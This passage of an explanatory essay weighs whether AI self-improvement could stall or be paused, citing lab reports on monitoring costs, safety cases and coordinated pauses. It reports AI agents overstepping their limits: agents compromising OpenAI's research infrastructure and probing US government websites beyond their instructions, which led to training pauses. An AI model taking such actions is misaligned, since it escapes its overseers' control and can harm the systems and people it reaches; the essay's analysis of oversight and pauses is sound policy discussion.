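Anthropic thinks the evidence points towards the second future. It considers a stall unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving along the same curve, including some that are hard to measure, such as success at open-ended tasks. But Anthropic acknowledges that an S-shaped curve also looks exponential before it flattens. The measurements are good evidence that progress hadn't stalled by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about the next few years, especially if the obstacle is an ability that Anthropic's tests measure poorly.

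Even the second future has serious dangers. Anthropic warns that governments could use AI this productive to watch whole populations, and that others could use it to manipulate people on a scale no human team could match. Neither use would require AI that can build its successor alone. In the third future, the small faults in today's models might grow as each generation built the next, until people lost control. AI that is better at research might also solve this problem. But Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts doubt that safety research would keep up if AI progress accelerated rapidly, and OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

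Other researchers expect AI to improve more slowly. Nathan Lambert predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential. Whitfill and colleagues forecast that slower growth in computing power could delay AI that can complete month-long tasks by four years, from 2029 to 2033, although their model leaves out the possibility of a software explosion. If these forecasts are right, an early loss of control is less likely, but AI could still be dangerous. AI reached OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold in 2026, three years before the earlier of the two dates for month-long tasks.

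### Could people stall the loop on purpose?

A stall could come from a developer's decision rather than a technical barrier. OpenAI slowed its own research twice in 2026 because its agents had escaped their intended limits.

In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and on 20 July it temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

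The second pause came in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI halted training hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. The company has since resumed training but expects to have to pause again.

Both pauses were short, so they delayed the loop without ending it. Some of the new safeguards continue to use resources. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the AI activity it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, that would leave about a sixth less for the activity. But this reduction would happen only once, and it wouldn't stop progress from accelerating afterwards.

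Restricting one model may do little to slow a laboratory. On 7 August, OpenAI limited Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while that used for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall.

Those percentages imply that about 25 of every 100 chips doing this work before the restriction were running Astra-class models and 75 were running others. A week later, about 10 were running Astra-class models and 87 were running others, so the total had fallen by only two or three. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with researchers moving some of their work to other models, and colleagues reported the same.

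The figures cover only one week and one kind of training. Chips that moved to a weaker model may also have contributed less to dangerous abilities, so research probably slowed by more than the small fall in chip use suggests. But stalling the whole loop would require limiting the laboratory's total research or directing the freed chips to something else, such as safety work. OpenAI itself argues that plans to slow AI should consider what happens to the computing power they free.

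Companies face the same problem, because if one laboratory stopped, its rivals could carry on and take the lead. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way everyone could verify. That would require several laboratories in several countries to agree on what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. They would also need a way to check compliance, which is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

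Governments could help enforce such an agreement, but there isn't enough political support yet. In September, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Trump then told reporters that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", Condon reports. A coordinated pause is possible, but it would be unwise to rely on one happening in time.

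### What could people do with the extra time?

The most urgent job would be to fix software. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage over attackers. Defenders could use this period to find and repair flaws before strong hacking abilities become widely available. Organisations would still have to install the repairs, and many have put off basic security work for years.

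Even if the leading laboratories stalled, this window wouldn't stay open indefinitely, because other developers could catch up and give more people access to the same abilities. For cyberattacks, the length of the window depends partly on how quickly those abilities spread.

Developers could also use a stall to find out whether their models are safe for reasons other than being too weak to do harm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be required before any leading reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, the kind of detailed, evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as in those industries, because new abilities bring unexpected behaviour. Making them rigorous would be easier if abilities changed slowly,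 since the evidence wouldn't go out of date with each new model.

A long enough stall would give governments time to set up independent bodies to test models and to develop ways of verifying a pause. Anthropic points out that earlier arms control systems took decades to build. A stall of a few months would be enough to repair some software and improve a laboratory's monitoring, but probably not to establish a trusted international inspection system.

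Nobody would know in advance how long a stall would last. One caused by a chip shortage might end when new factories opened, while one caused by a missing idea could end as soon as somebody had it. Governments and companies might also mistake the stall for proof that the danger had passed and prepare less. It is therefore safest to start slow work, such as building inspection systems, before a stall begins.
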